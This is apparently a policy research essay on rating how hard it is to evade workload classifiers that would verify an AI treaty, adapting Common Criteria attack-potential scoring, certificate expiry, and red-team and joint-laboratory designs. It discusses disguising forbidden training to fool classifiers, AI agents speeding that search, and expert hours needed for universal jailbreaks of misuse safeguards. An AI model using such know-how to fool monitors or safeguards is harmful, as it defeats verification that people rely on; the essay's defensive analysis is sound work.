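Both the effort needed to devise an attack and the cost of running it can fall over time. A resistance level records what the easiest known attack required when the product was evaluated. Researchers then publish better methods and tools get cheaper, while the certified product stays the same. AI systems have also begun to do some of the work that used to require specialists.

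### From High to Basic on an unchanged chip

Under ENISA's smartcard rules, the certification body sets a cut-off date for a new kind of attack, and the EU scheme harmonises that date. After the cut-off, evaluators count only the effort of applying the known method to the product under test.

Expertise points can fall too. Under ENISA's definitions, only an expert can carry out an attack from a new research paper, while a proficient attacker needs a detailed procedure. Publishing such a procedure with working software can therefore lower the required expertise from expert to proficient.

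A hypothetical attack on one chip shows how far a score can fall. At first, the attack is new, takes more than a month to devise and needs experts in two fields. Later, the rating no longer counts the work of inventing the method, only the work of adapting it to this chip, which one expert can do within a month. Somebody then publishes step-by-step instructions and software, and finally the price of the measuring equipment drops below €10,000.

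| Points | New method | Invention no longer counts | Instructions and software published | Equipment gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Identification: expertise | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Identification: sensitive knowledge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Identification: equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Exploitation: time | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
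| Exploitation: equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 27 | 21 | 17 |
| Chip resists attackers up to | High | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

ENISA expects this kind of drift and plans to revise its equipment tables as computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to get. It also keeps a catalogue of attack methods, which experts from across the industry update when the state of the art changes. Laboratories have to consider at least the attacks in the catalogue, and ENISA encourages them to look for others. The public version gives only outlines, while the certification bodies hold the details and sample ratings. Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families of disguise could start a similar catalogue for workload classifiers.

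Under a treaty, the points for inventing a disguise should instead lapse on the day the parties receive the red team's full findings, because a government that plans to cheat would then have a working disguise without having to invent it. Inspectors would need a repaired classifier by that day. Keeping the details secret would delay the problem, but an evader might discover the same disguise privately, and the certification body could not know that the old score was out of date.

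### Expiry, reassessment and withdrawal

A certificate does not change automatically when an attack gets easier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, which set up the EU's Common Criteria scheme, allows a certificate to last up to five years, or longer if the national authority approves. The certificate holder, usually the product's maker, has to watch for new vulnerabilities during that time.

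When the certificate holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must analyse how it affects the product and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential. If the attack needs more effort than the certificate covers, the vulnerability is residual and the certificate stands. If the attack needs less and the holder can fix the problem, the certification body reviews the certificate in light of the proposed fix. If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. In the example above, a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5 would fail its requirement as soon as the score fell to 27.

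Certificate holders can also ask for a re-assessment of an unchanged product because attackers have improved. The laboratory that did the original evaluation reuses results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. Under the European Commission's amendment of December 2025, if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

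A certification body can start a review itself if it has good reason, but the rules don't require re-assessment at regular intervals within the five years. National authorities have to check at least 4% of certificates each year. They choose which ones according to risk, but if they chose 4% at random each year, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked in five years (1 − 0.96^5). Revised scoring tables apply only to certifications and re-assessments that start after the revision takes effect. A certificate can therefore remain valid for years with a score that the current rules would not support.

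Frequent rescoring takes a lot of work. Malacario and colleagues count about 40,700 vulnerabilities published in 2024, or 111 a day. Only a few affect any one product, but each of those can require work from the holder, the laboratory and the certification body. Malacario and colleagues propose estimating attack potential automatically from CVSS, a widely used severity score that most published vulnerabilities already have. That could help with the ordinary software around a classifier, but new ways of disguising training have no CVSS score.

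Two of the EU's procedures would be risky under a treaty. The first is suspension, which can last 42 days, or up to a year with extensions. A suspended certificate formally remains valid while the holder works on a remedy. A thousand H100 chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, so an evader could finish a forbidden run within a single 42-day suspension. A treaty would need to specify safeguards during a suspension, such as more inspectors on site or a temporary shutdown.

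The other is repair. The Commission's amendment treats a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires a re-evaluation. If the vulnerability is critical, a certificate holder with an approved patching procedure may install the fix while the laboratory is still checking it. A treaty body might want classifier fixes installed as quickly, but Kimpson found that training a classifier on disguised workloads can make it worse at recognising permitted work.

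A repair can also help attackers. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, describes attackers who use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program within minutes and find the flaw that the patch fixes. A state that receives each version of a classifier could compare them in the same way and learn which disguises the old one missed. Inspectors would therefore have to update the classifier at every facility at almost the same time.

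Classifiers have one advantage over smartcards here, because inspectors who store the readings can later run a repaired classifier on them and find training that the old version missed. This would expose the violation, though it would not undo the training, and the prospect of being caught later might deter some evaders.

### Scoring an attacker who uses an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to carry out tasks with many steps. In May 2026, O'Donoghue listed agentic AI as a new topic for GlobalPlatform's planned ratings of software attacks. The entry appears under time, which suggests that the group expects agents mainly to speed up attacks. The same list includes the idea of counting the time needed to reconstruct a product's design instead of awarding points for inside knowledge. If agents can reconstruct designs quickly, keeping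 a design secret will protect a product less.

The general Common Criteria table shows how much is at stake. A disguise that takes an expert five months to devise from a published design scores 21, so the classifier resists attackers up to Moderate. If a proficient engineer with an agent can find the same disguise in three days, the time score falls from 15 to 1. The rest depends on how the laboratory classifies the agent:

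| How the laboratory treats the agent | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Classifier resists attackers up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | no rating |
| An expert member of the team | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | no rating |
| Bespoke equipment | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | Basic |

ENISA's smartcard rules support treating AI assistance as equipment, because they count online services as equipment and define expertise by what the attacker can do. An agent that anyone can rent cheaply would be standard equipment. A powerful model that its developer has not released might count as bespoke, but a state capable of breaking the treaty may well have such a model already. A treaty body should therefore give no points for access to one. The proposed agreements would let countries keep using their existing models, so running agents to search for disguises could itself be permitted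 inference.

The choice of category affects the rating less than the time saved does. All three totals are far below 21, and the classifier loses at least two grades.

ENISA also tells laboratories to rate the difficulty for an outsider and to ignore procedures that exist only inside the laboratory. If a laboratory finds an attack with its own AI tools, it has to ask whether attackers have similar tools. Criminals who attack bank cards may not have them, at least for a while, but the laboratory should assume that a state evader does.

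Common Criteria specialists took up the subject at their conference in Rome (28 September to 1 October 2026). A panel announcement, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping and mentions the risk that evaluators will lose their skills. No certification body appears to have published a rule for scoring an attacker who uses AI.

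ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 25959, a draft standard on applying attack potential to deep learning. Eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are developing attack scenarios and a way to measure the effort each one takes. They may later test the method on a model product. The draft covers attacks on AI systems, including inputs designed to mislead a model, which makes it the closest existing project to a rating for workload classifiers. Its scope may need to be wider, however, because Rahman and Tajdari's random forest does not use deep learning.

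### How much faster does AI make the work?

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert would need for various cybersecurity tasks. In early 2023, the longest tasks that models could complete half the time would have taken an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they would have taken over an hour, and the length was doubling at least every eight months. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

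Long attacks with several stages were still difficult for models at that time. In a simulated network, they increasingly succeeded at the easiest of the first three stages but rarely at the other two. In biology, the institute found that AI could cut the time needed to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in laboratories, from weeks to days, although models could not yet do the whole job alone.

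Models have improved since. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of security flaws on its own, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence in June found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This distinction matters for workload classifiers because the difficult part of evading them is finding a disguise that works.

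None of these measurements covers disguised training. The cybersecurity tasks have a definite solution that a program can check within moments, whereas an evader has to fool the classifier and also end up with a useful model, which takes much longer to check. Skill at breaking into computers may therefore be a poor predictor of skill at disguising workloads.

Even so, agents will probably be good at the first half of that problem, because an evader with a copy of the classifier can get a clear score for every attempt, and each attempt is short. Eight chips could do all the computing in Rahman and Tajdari's study in about 15 hours, and an agent could run experiments on that scale day and night. Attacks on smartcards often require someone to prepare the cards' chips and adjust instruments by hand, so AI may lower the ratings of classifiers faster than those of smartcards.

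AI can also help evaluators. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, has built its own AI pipeline that tests systems by attacking them. A laboratory that uses similar tools should find more of the easy attacks before it issues a certificate. New ratings might then be lower than old ones but more reliable, and parties could misread the drop as a sign that classifiers were getting worse.

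### Hours needed to defeat AI misuse filters

Testers already measure some AI safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate programs that monitor the conversation. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these protections, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

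| Source | Safeguard tested | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | biological misuse, earlier system | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | biological misuse, system released six months later | over 7 hours |
| Davies | biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Davies | other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| The Star | hacking advice, newest ChatGPT in May 2026 | about 6 hours |

The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold increase. A publicly known weakness was enough to defeat the earlier system, but the later one required a new attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) stressed that progress was uneven. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Davies attributed the gains to investment in safeguards, since a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack.

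The figure for hacking advice comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It suggests that strong protection had spread beyond biology, but it does not extend the earlier trend because it concerns a different system and type of request. By the time of its report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Attack-potential points would not reflect most of this progress. On the general table, both 10 minutes and 7 hours count as less than a day and score zero for time. If both attacks needed an expert and nothing else, both would score 6, and neither system would earn a rating. On the smartcard table, the later system would gain only one point for identification. A treaty body that published only the grade would give developers no credit for making evasion 40 times slower, even though it may want to encourage such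 improvements.

Hours are more informative, but they depend on the testers and their tools. One team may find an attack early by luck, so a single figure per system is a poor estimate of the typical time. Better tools can also shorten an attack. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It took time to develop, but later testers can reuse it. If testers break the next system in an hour, the reason could be a weaker safeguard or a better tool.

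### Compute and money as alternatives

Measuring an attack in money combines the work of people and machines in one figure. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI ranked the safeguards of four leading AI models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. For the two that held, the test shows only how much testers spent without success, so the price of defeating them is unknown.

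Prices are a weaker guide to what a state can do, because a government may pay its specialists far less than the market rate and may already own the chips it needs for practice. Prices also don't show how many people a disguise needs, which affects how easy the project is to keep secret.

Computing is easier to count than expert effort, but the amount an agent needs also changes quickly. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, improving the software around a model cut the text it had to process to about 13% of the original for a similar success rate. With the same reduction, a search for a disguise that needed $10,000 of computing would need $1,300, using the same model. A better model might reduce the cost further or find disguises that the old one could not find with any amount of computing.

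No single unit of effort is likely to stay stable, so a certificate should record the red team's labour, computing and total cost, along with the date and the exact AI models and tools the team had. A later team could then repeat the work with newer tools and see what had changed.

Repeating the test on an old classifier would be especially useful. The treaty body could keep one version unchanged and have new red teams attack it every year, without access to earlier findings. If hiding training from it took 20 person-months in the first year and five in the second, that would be evidence that other ratings from the first year were also too high. The teams would need similar skills from year to year, and several would have to take part each time to reduce the effect of luck.

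Such tests would also help the body decide how long a certificate should last. If the effort needed to defeat a classifier halves every h months, a classifier that starts at effort E falls to the minimum acceptable effort, E_min, after

h × log₂(E / E_min) months.

Suppose a certified classifier must take at least 15 person-months to evade, and a new one takes 60. The certificate could last four years if that effort halves every two years, but only 16 months if it halves every eight months. At the faster rate, the same evasion would take about ten days of work after five years, the EU's usual maximum for a certificate. Nobody has measured the halving time for workload classifiers. The eight-month figure is only an illustration, and matches the doubling time for AI cybersecurity tasks, which is a different quantity. Until a treaty body has its own measurements, it would be safer to issue short-lived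 certificates and retest whenever a much more capable AI model appears.

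## Who would assign the rating and who would accept it

Frequent retests mean frequent scoring, and each score is partly a negotiated judgement. In Common Criteria, the certification body settles disputes between the laboratory and the developer, and companies accept this because they agreed to its authority before the evaluation began. Rival governments share no such authority. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's agency decide whether a disguise took one month of work or five.

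### How far countries accept one another's certificates

Countries accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* listed 36 countries in September 2026. Half issue certificates, and the other half only accept them.

The arrangement covers only the lower levels. *International Agreements*, by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4, but that the version in force since September 2014 generally stops at EAL2. The limit can be higher for a type of product if an international group of specialists has written a shared protection profile with its own test methods. To reach EAL4, the group must show that the work is objective enough for every member's scheme to carry out.

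European governments went further in SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010). It is open only to government bodies from the EU and from EFTA, a trade association that includes Norway and Switzerland. Members recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4, and recognise higher-level certificates only in two technical domains, smartcards and devices with security boxes.

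Each assurance level includes a level of vulnerability analysis, so these limits also determine how strong an attacker the recognised rating covers:

| Agreement | Recognition stops at | Attacker covered |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA, in general | EAL2 | Basic |
| CCRA, some products with a shared profile | EAL4 | Enhanced-Basic |
| SOG-IS, in general | EAL4 | Enhanced-Basic |
| SOG-IS, two technical domains | up to EAL7 | High |

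The 36 countries have therefore promised to accept one another's judgement mainly on whether a product can resist attackers with Basic attack potential. Under a treaty, rival countries would have to accept such judgements about resistance to attacks by states.

Despite this promise, buyers and governments may distrust a certificate. Canada's Common Criteria page advises buyers not to rely on a certificate alone, and to consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin as well. SOG-IS members may refuse a certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

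### Why so few countries share the high levels

SOG-IS members test one another's technical judgement before they rely on it. A certification body that wants recognition above EAL4 must have been recognised at EAL4 for more than a year and have at least three recognised certificates. The managing committee can then choose products for the applicant to attack, send experts from other member countries to assess the results, and inspect the laboratories. Every member has to vote in favour of a new certification body, so a single abstention blocks it. The committee aims to reassess each body at least every five years.

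The five bodies that ANSSI lists as having qualified for smartcards are those of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The British body stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that the body saw little demand from developers and thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security. A treaty might have only a handful of classifiers to certify, so its laboratories could also see little demand. They would need regular practice attacks to keep their skills, whether or not a certificate was due.

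The EU's Common Criteria scheme builds on the SOG-IS agreement, as Lexaris notes, but gives private companies a larger role. CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) says that national certification bodies may not issue new certificates after 27 February 2026 and that private bodies take over the work. SOG-IS had excluded purely commercial bodies because its members considered recognition a matter of trust between governments.

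As a compromise, the CCRA has a government organisation license the private body and check each certificate before it may carry the CCRA mark. A certificate that fails this check remains valid in the EU, but other CCRA members need not recognise it. Private laboratories could likewise test classifiers for a treaty, but each government would probably want its own officials to examine the evidence before it accepted a rating. Unlike EU countries, the United States and China have no common laws and courts to rely on if a certificate turns out to be wrong.

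### Where China and Russia stand

Neither China nor Russia is a member of the CCRA or eligible for SOG-IS. Sun and colleagues report that both countries still use Common Criteria, China through its own version, GB/T 18336, and Russia in its national scheme. Chinese editors are also helping to write the draft ISO/IEC standard on scoring attacks against deep learning.

Chinese, Russian and American specialists could therefore discuss a classifier's rating in largely the same vocabulary, but they have no history of checking one another's decisions. A shared text defines "expert" and "sensitive", but evaluators learn how to apply those terms by scoring the same attacks and arguing about the results.

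Rival states can both belong to the CCRA. India issues certificates under it, and Pakistan has joined as a country that accepts them. But members generally recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL2, so shared membership is weak evidence that rivals would trust each other's high ratings.

### Secret examples and shared scores

Evaluators score consistently partly because they know how others scored similar attacks, and much of that knowledge is confidential. According to O'Donoghue, each member organisation may send at most two people to GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, and they need suitable expertise, a non-disclosure agreement and an encryption key for receiving documents. The group accepts members from any country and aims to make assessments more comparable while letting each evaluator judge independently.

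SOG-IS members mark confidential papers, number them and post them in double envelopes. Normally only the recipient's own staff and officials who need the information may read them, and the duty of secrecy continues after the agreement ends. The laboratory's technical report can describe exploitable weaknesses and justify the verdicts, but the public certification report should contain no protected information. A buyer therefore sees the grade without the evidence and has to trust the few people who saw both.

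Keeping attack methods secret makes sense for bank cards, because a published attack could help thieves for as long as the cards remain in use. The people who share the secrets also want the cards to be secure. Under a treaty, however, some of the people who need to see the evidence may work for a government that wants to cheat. The strongest evidence for a classifier's rating is the best evasion that a red team finds, and such a government could use that evasion to defeat the classifier.

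The parties could still build a set of shared examples from published disguises that current classifiers reliably catch. Specialists from each side could score these disguises separately, compare their points and write down why they differed. This would reveal little that a state could use, although agreement on easy cases might not carry over to hard ones.

### Proving that an evasion exists without revealing it

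A red team could prove that a new disguise works before explaining how. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a related technique for records of AI workloads. A data centre's operator keeps the records and gives inspectors only their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. Inspectors can later request a random sample of the records and check it against the hashes inside a secure facility. Any change to a record would change its hash, so the operator cannot rewrite records undetected after learning which ones the inspectors want.

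For an evasion, the procedure could have four steps:

1. The red team writes a full description of the disguise and publishes its hash.
2. In a guarded test facility, it runs a mix of disguised training and permitted work in random order. Observers from the other parties see only when the classifier raises an alarm.
3. The observers learn which runs were training, and check that those runs produced useful models.
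4. Once inspectors have installed a repaired classifier, the team releases the description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

The classifier's rating would fall after the third step. The test facility would have to erase its readings, because a record of the disguised runs might reveal how the disguise works.

A serious problem arises between the last two steps. The classifier's developers need the details of a weakness early so that they can repair it. If they work for one of the rival governments, that government learns how to exploit the weakness before the others do. A small repair team with members from several countries would spread this advantage more evenly but make a leak more likely.

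### A joint laboratory

In a joint laboratory, specialists from both sides would attack the same frozen version of the classifier and keep a single log of their hours. They could settle disagreements by examining the evidence together, and neither government could later claim that the other had tested something different.

Rivals have worked this closely before. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years under an arrangement that began in the Cold War. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But both groups had a simpler task, because they watched for banned missiles leaving the gate and did not have to estimate how much effort it would take to hide one.

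The two sides would find it difficult to agree on equipment. Baker and colleagues write that verification still needs small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, among other infrastructure. Cankaya assumes that a government will not trust any information-processing chip made outside its control, even after inspecting it. Each side could bring its own measuring devices and compare the results, so that they could detect many faults without trusting a common supplier.

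The main weakness of a joint laboratory is that both governments learn of every discovery at once. A government that wants to keep an evasion for itself could tell its specialists to withhold their best ideas. The laboratory would then record months of apparently serious work and give the classifier too high a rating.

### Parallel national ratings

Each government could instead test the classifier with its own red team, and the parties could publish the ratings side by side. No government would have to accept another's judgement, and each could use secret skills it would never bring to a joint laboratory. Teams that work separately are also less likely to overlook the same things. Separate testing fits the history of bilateral arms control. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other directly in 95% of the bilateral cases.

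Suppose the American team rates a classifier High and the Chinese team rates it Basic. China may have found an easy disguise that the Americans missed, or it may want to discredit the classifier. A blind demonstration would help distinguish these explanations. If China declined to give one, the United States could reasonably keep its own rating, though it would not know whether China was bluffing.

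High ratings from both governments would be more reassuring, but they could mean that both had found evasions and kept them secret. For an agreement between two powers, parallel ratings with a shared demonstration facility seem most practical, because each party has to trust the other only on results it can check.

### An international body

With more parties, separate ratings become hard to manage. If 20 countries each assessed the other 19 countries' classifiers, they would produce 380 ratings. An international body could produce one rating for each classifier, and countries would find the body's conclusions harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases and bilateral treaties in 4.9%. They propose a new organisation for AI, modelled partly on the one that enforces the ban on chemical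 weapons.

Staffing a red team would be expensive. By one estimate, international arms inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. A ten-person team would therefore cost about $1 million a year on inspectors' salaries and $5–30 million on industry salaries. That is a small expense for a treaty between major powers, but an international organisation may struggle to justify paying specialists many times what it pays its other staff.

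Staff turnover creates another risk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits its staff to seven years and loses expertise as a result. If a rating body with 70 attack specialists had the same limit, at least ten would leave in an average year, taking with them their knowledge of evasions that had not yet been fixed.

The body's voting rules would matter as much as its staff. SOG-IS gives each country one vote and decides most matters by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach unanimity. A country that rejects the outcome of a dispute can refuse to recognise the certificate. Such a refusal might mean a second evaluation for a payment terminal, but under a treaty it could mean that a major power no longer believes the others are complying.

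A body could avoid some of these votes by agreeing on automatic consequences in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states rarely demand special inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator, so they want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. Similarly, a successful blind demonstration could lower a classifier's rating without a vote against its developer.

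### Open challenges with rewards

An open challenge would publish the classifier and pay anyone who defeats it. It could attract far more people than any laboratory employs, including specialists with unusual ideas, and outsiders could check the results. Baker and colleagues suggest that red teaming could come from companies, intelligence agencies and a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. Cankaya points out that after an open search, an attacker would need a method that the search had missed.

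An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of resistance, however, because the organisers may not know how many people tried or for how long. They could ask entrants to register and log their work, but someone who finds a good evasion might prefer to sell it to a government. A state that would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on secret training could easily offer more than a $1 million prize.

Open challenges are most useful before any facility relies on the classifier, because developers can then repair and publish each weakness without helping anyone break a treaty. Later challenges could use retired versions, provided the current version no longer has the same weaknesses.

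### Who gains from a wrong rating?

In ordinary certification, the developer hires the laboratory, as Canada's Common Criteria page explains. This gives the laboratory a reason to favor the developer, although the certification body's review limits how much it can do so. The developer has some reason to want an honest test, because a broken product can damage its business.

The incentives are worse if an inspected state pays for the test. A state that plans to cheat benefits from a weak classifier with a high rating, so it would want the laboratory to miss ways of evading the classifier. The parties could instead pay from a common fund and let the other side choose the laboratory. The fee should not depend on the grade, but a bonus for each evasion that others can reproduce would reward a thorough search.

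An inspected state may also know of an evasion and keep quiet. Whether this serves its interests depends partly on whether it relies on the same classifier to monitor its rivals. Let v be the value it places on being able to cheat, d the harm it would suffer if a rival cheated in the same way, and q the chance that the rival finds the evasion too. If disclosure leads to a repair that stops both of them, a self-interested state hides the evasion when

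v > q × d.

If a rival's cheating would harm a state twice as much as the state's own cheating would benefit it, the state does better to disclose an evasion once it thinks the rival has more than a 50% chance of finding it. AI agents that make evasions easier to find would raise that chance, which strengthens the case for disclosure. The argument fails if each side uses a different classifier, because the state can then keep an evasion of its rival's classifier secret without weakening its own monitoring.

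Red teams from countries without large AI data centres could help here, because those countries have little direct use for an evasion. An ally might still pay for it or press them to share it.

Inspecting states have mixed motives too. A low rating supports demands for more inspectors or access to code, and a government that dislikes the treaty could use the rating to argue that nobody can verify compliance. Requiring a demonstration for every low rating would prevent a state from inventing a weakness, but the state could still lie about effort, for example by claiming that a disguise took a week to develop when it took a year. Other parties can check how hard the disguise is to repeat by giving the instructions to a new team and timing it. They can't rerun the original discovery, so to check how long that took, they would need a log that observers had followed from the start.

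Inflating a classifier's rating would mislead mainly the governments that rely on the classifier. In the model that Cankaya uses, a state that wants to stay hidden refrains from cheating if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is four times the expected gain, even a 30% chance of detection is enough. An inflated rating could therefore deter a state that believed it. But Cankaya also expects attackers to test their methods in secret on replicas, and a state that has done so will trust its own results over the published rating.

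### Fixing the time instead of the score

A cheaper type of evaluation avoids some of these disputes by setting the amount of work in advance. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, the European standard EN 17640 lets whoever runs a certification scheme choose the tasks and the number of days for each. Evaluators may check documents, test whether the product works as described, look for known weaknesses and attack it. How demanding the tasks should be still depends on attack potential.

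France and Germany have national schemes of this kind, CSPN and BSZ. Their agreement to recognise each other's certificates, which ANSSI publishes, commits them to a comparable level of assurance and a common approach. A fixed budget does not remove the need for trust, because a skilled team and a careless one can spend the same number of days.

EN 17640 also warns that a fixed-time scheme is unlikely to cope with Moderate or High attack potential. Evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match attackers that strong. Even red teams with the classifier's full design would have far less time than a state would.

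The format may still suit rivals better than a grade does, because they would not need to agree on how many points an expert or a server is worth. Suppose each side sends ten specialists to attack the same version for six weeks, with the same computing budget and AI tools. Each team would spend about 14 person-months, more than four times what ENISA suggests for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5. The parties could then publish either that "neither team demonstrated an evasion in six weeks" or the day on which one succeeded.

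The parties could repeat the test after every major update and easily compare such results across versions. A team could still find an evasion in the second week and not report it, so the published result should always describe what the teams demonstrated, not what they were able to do.
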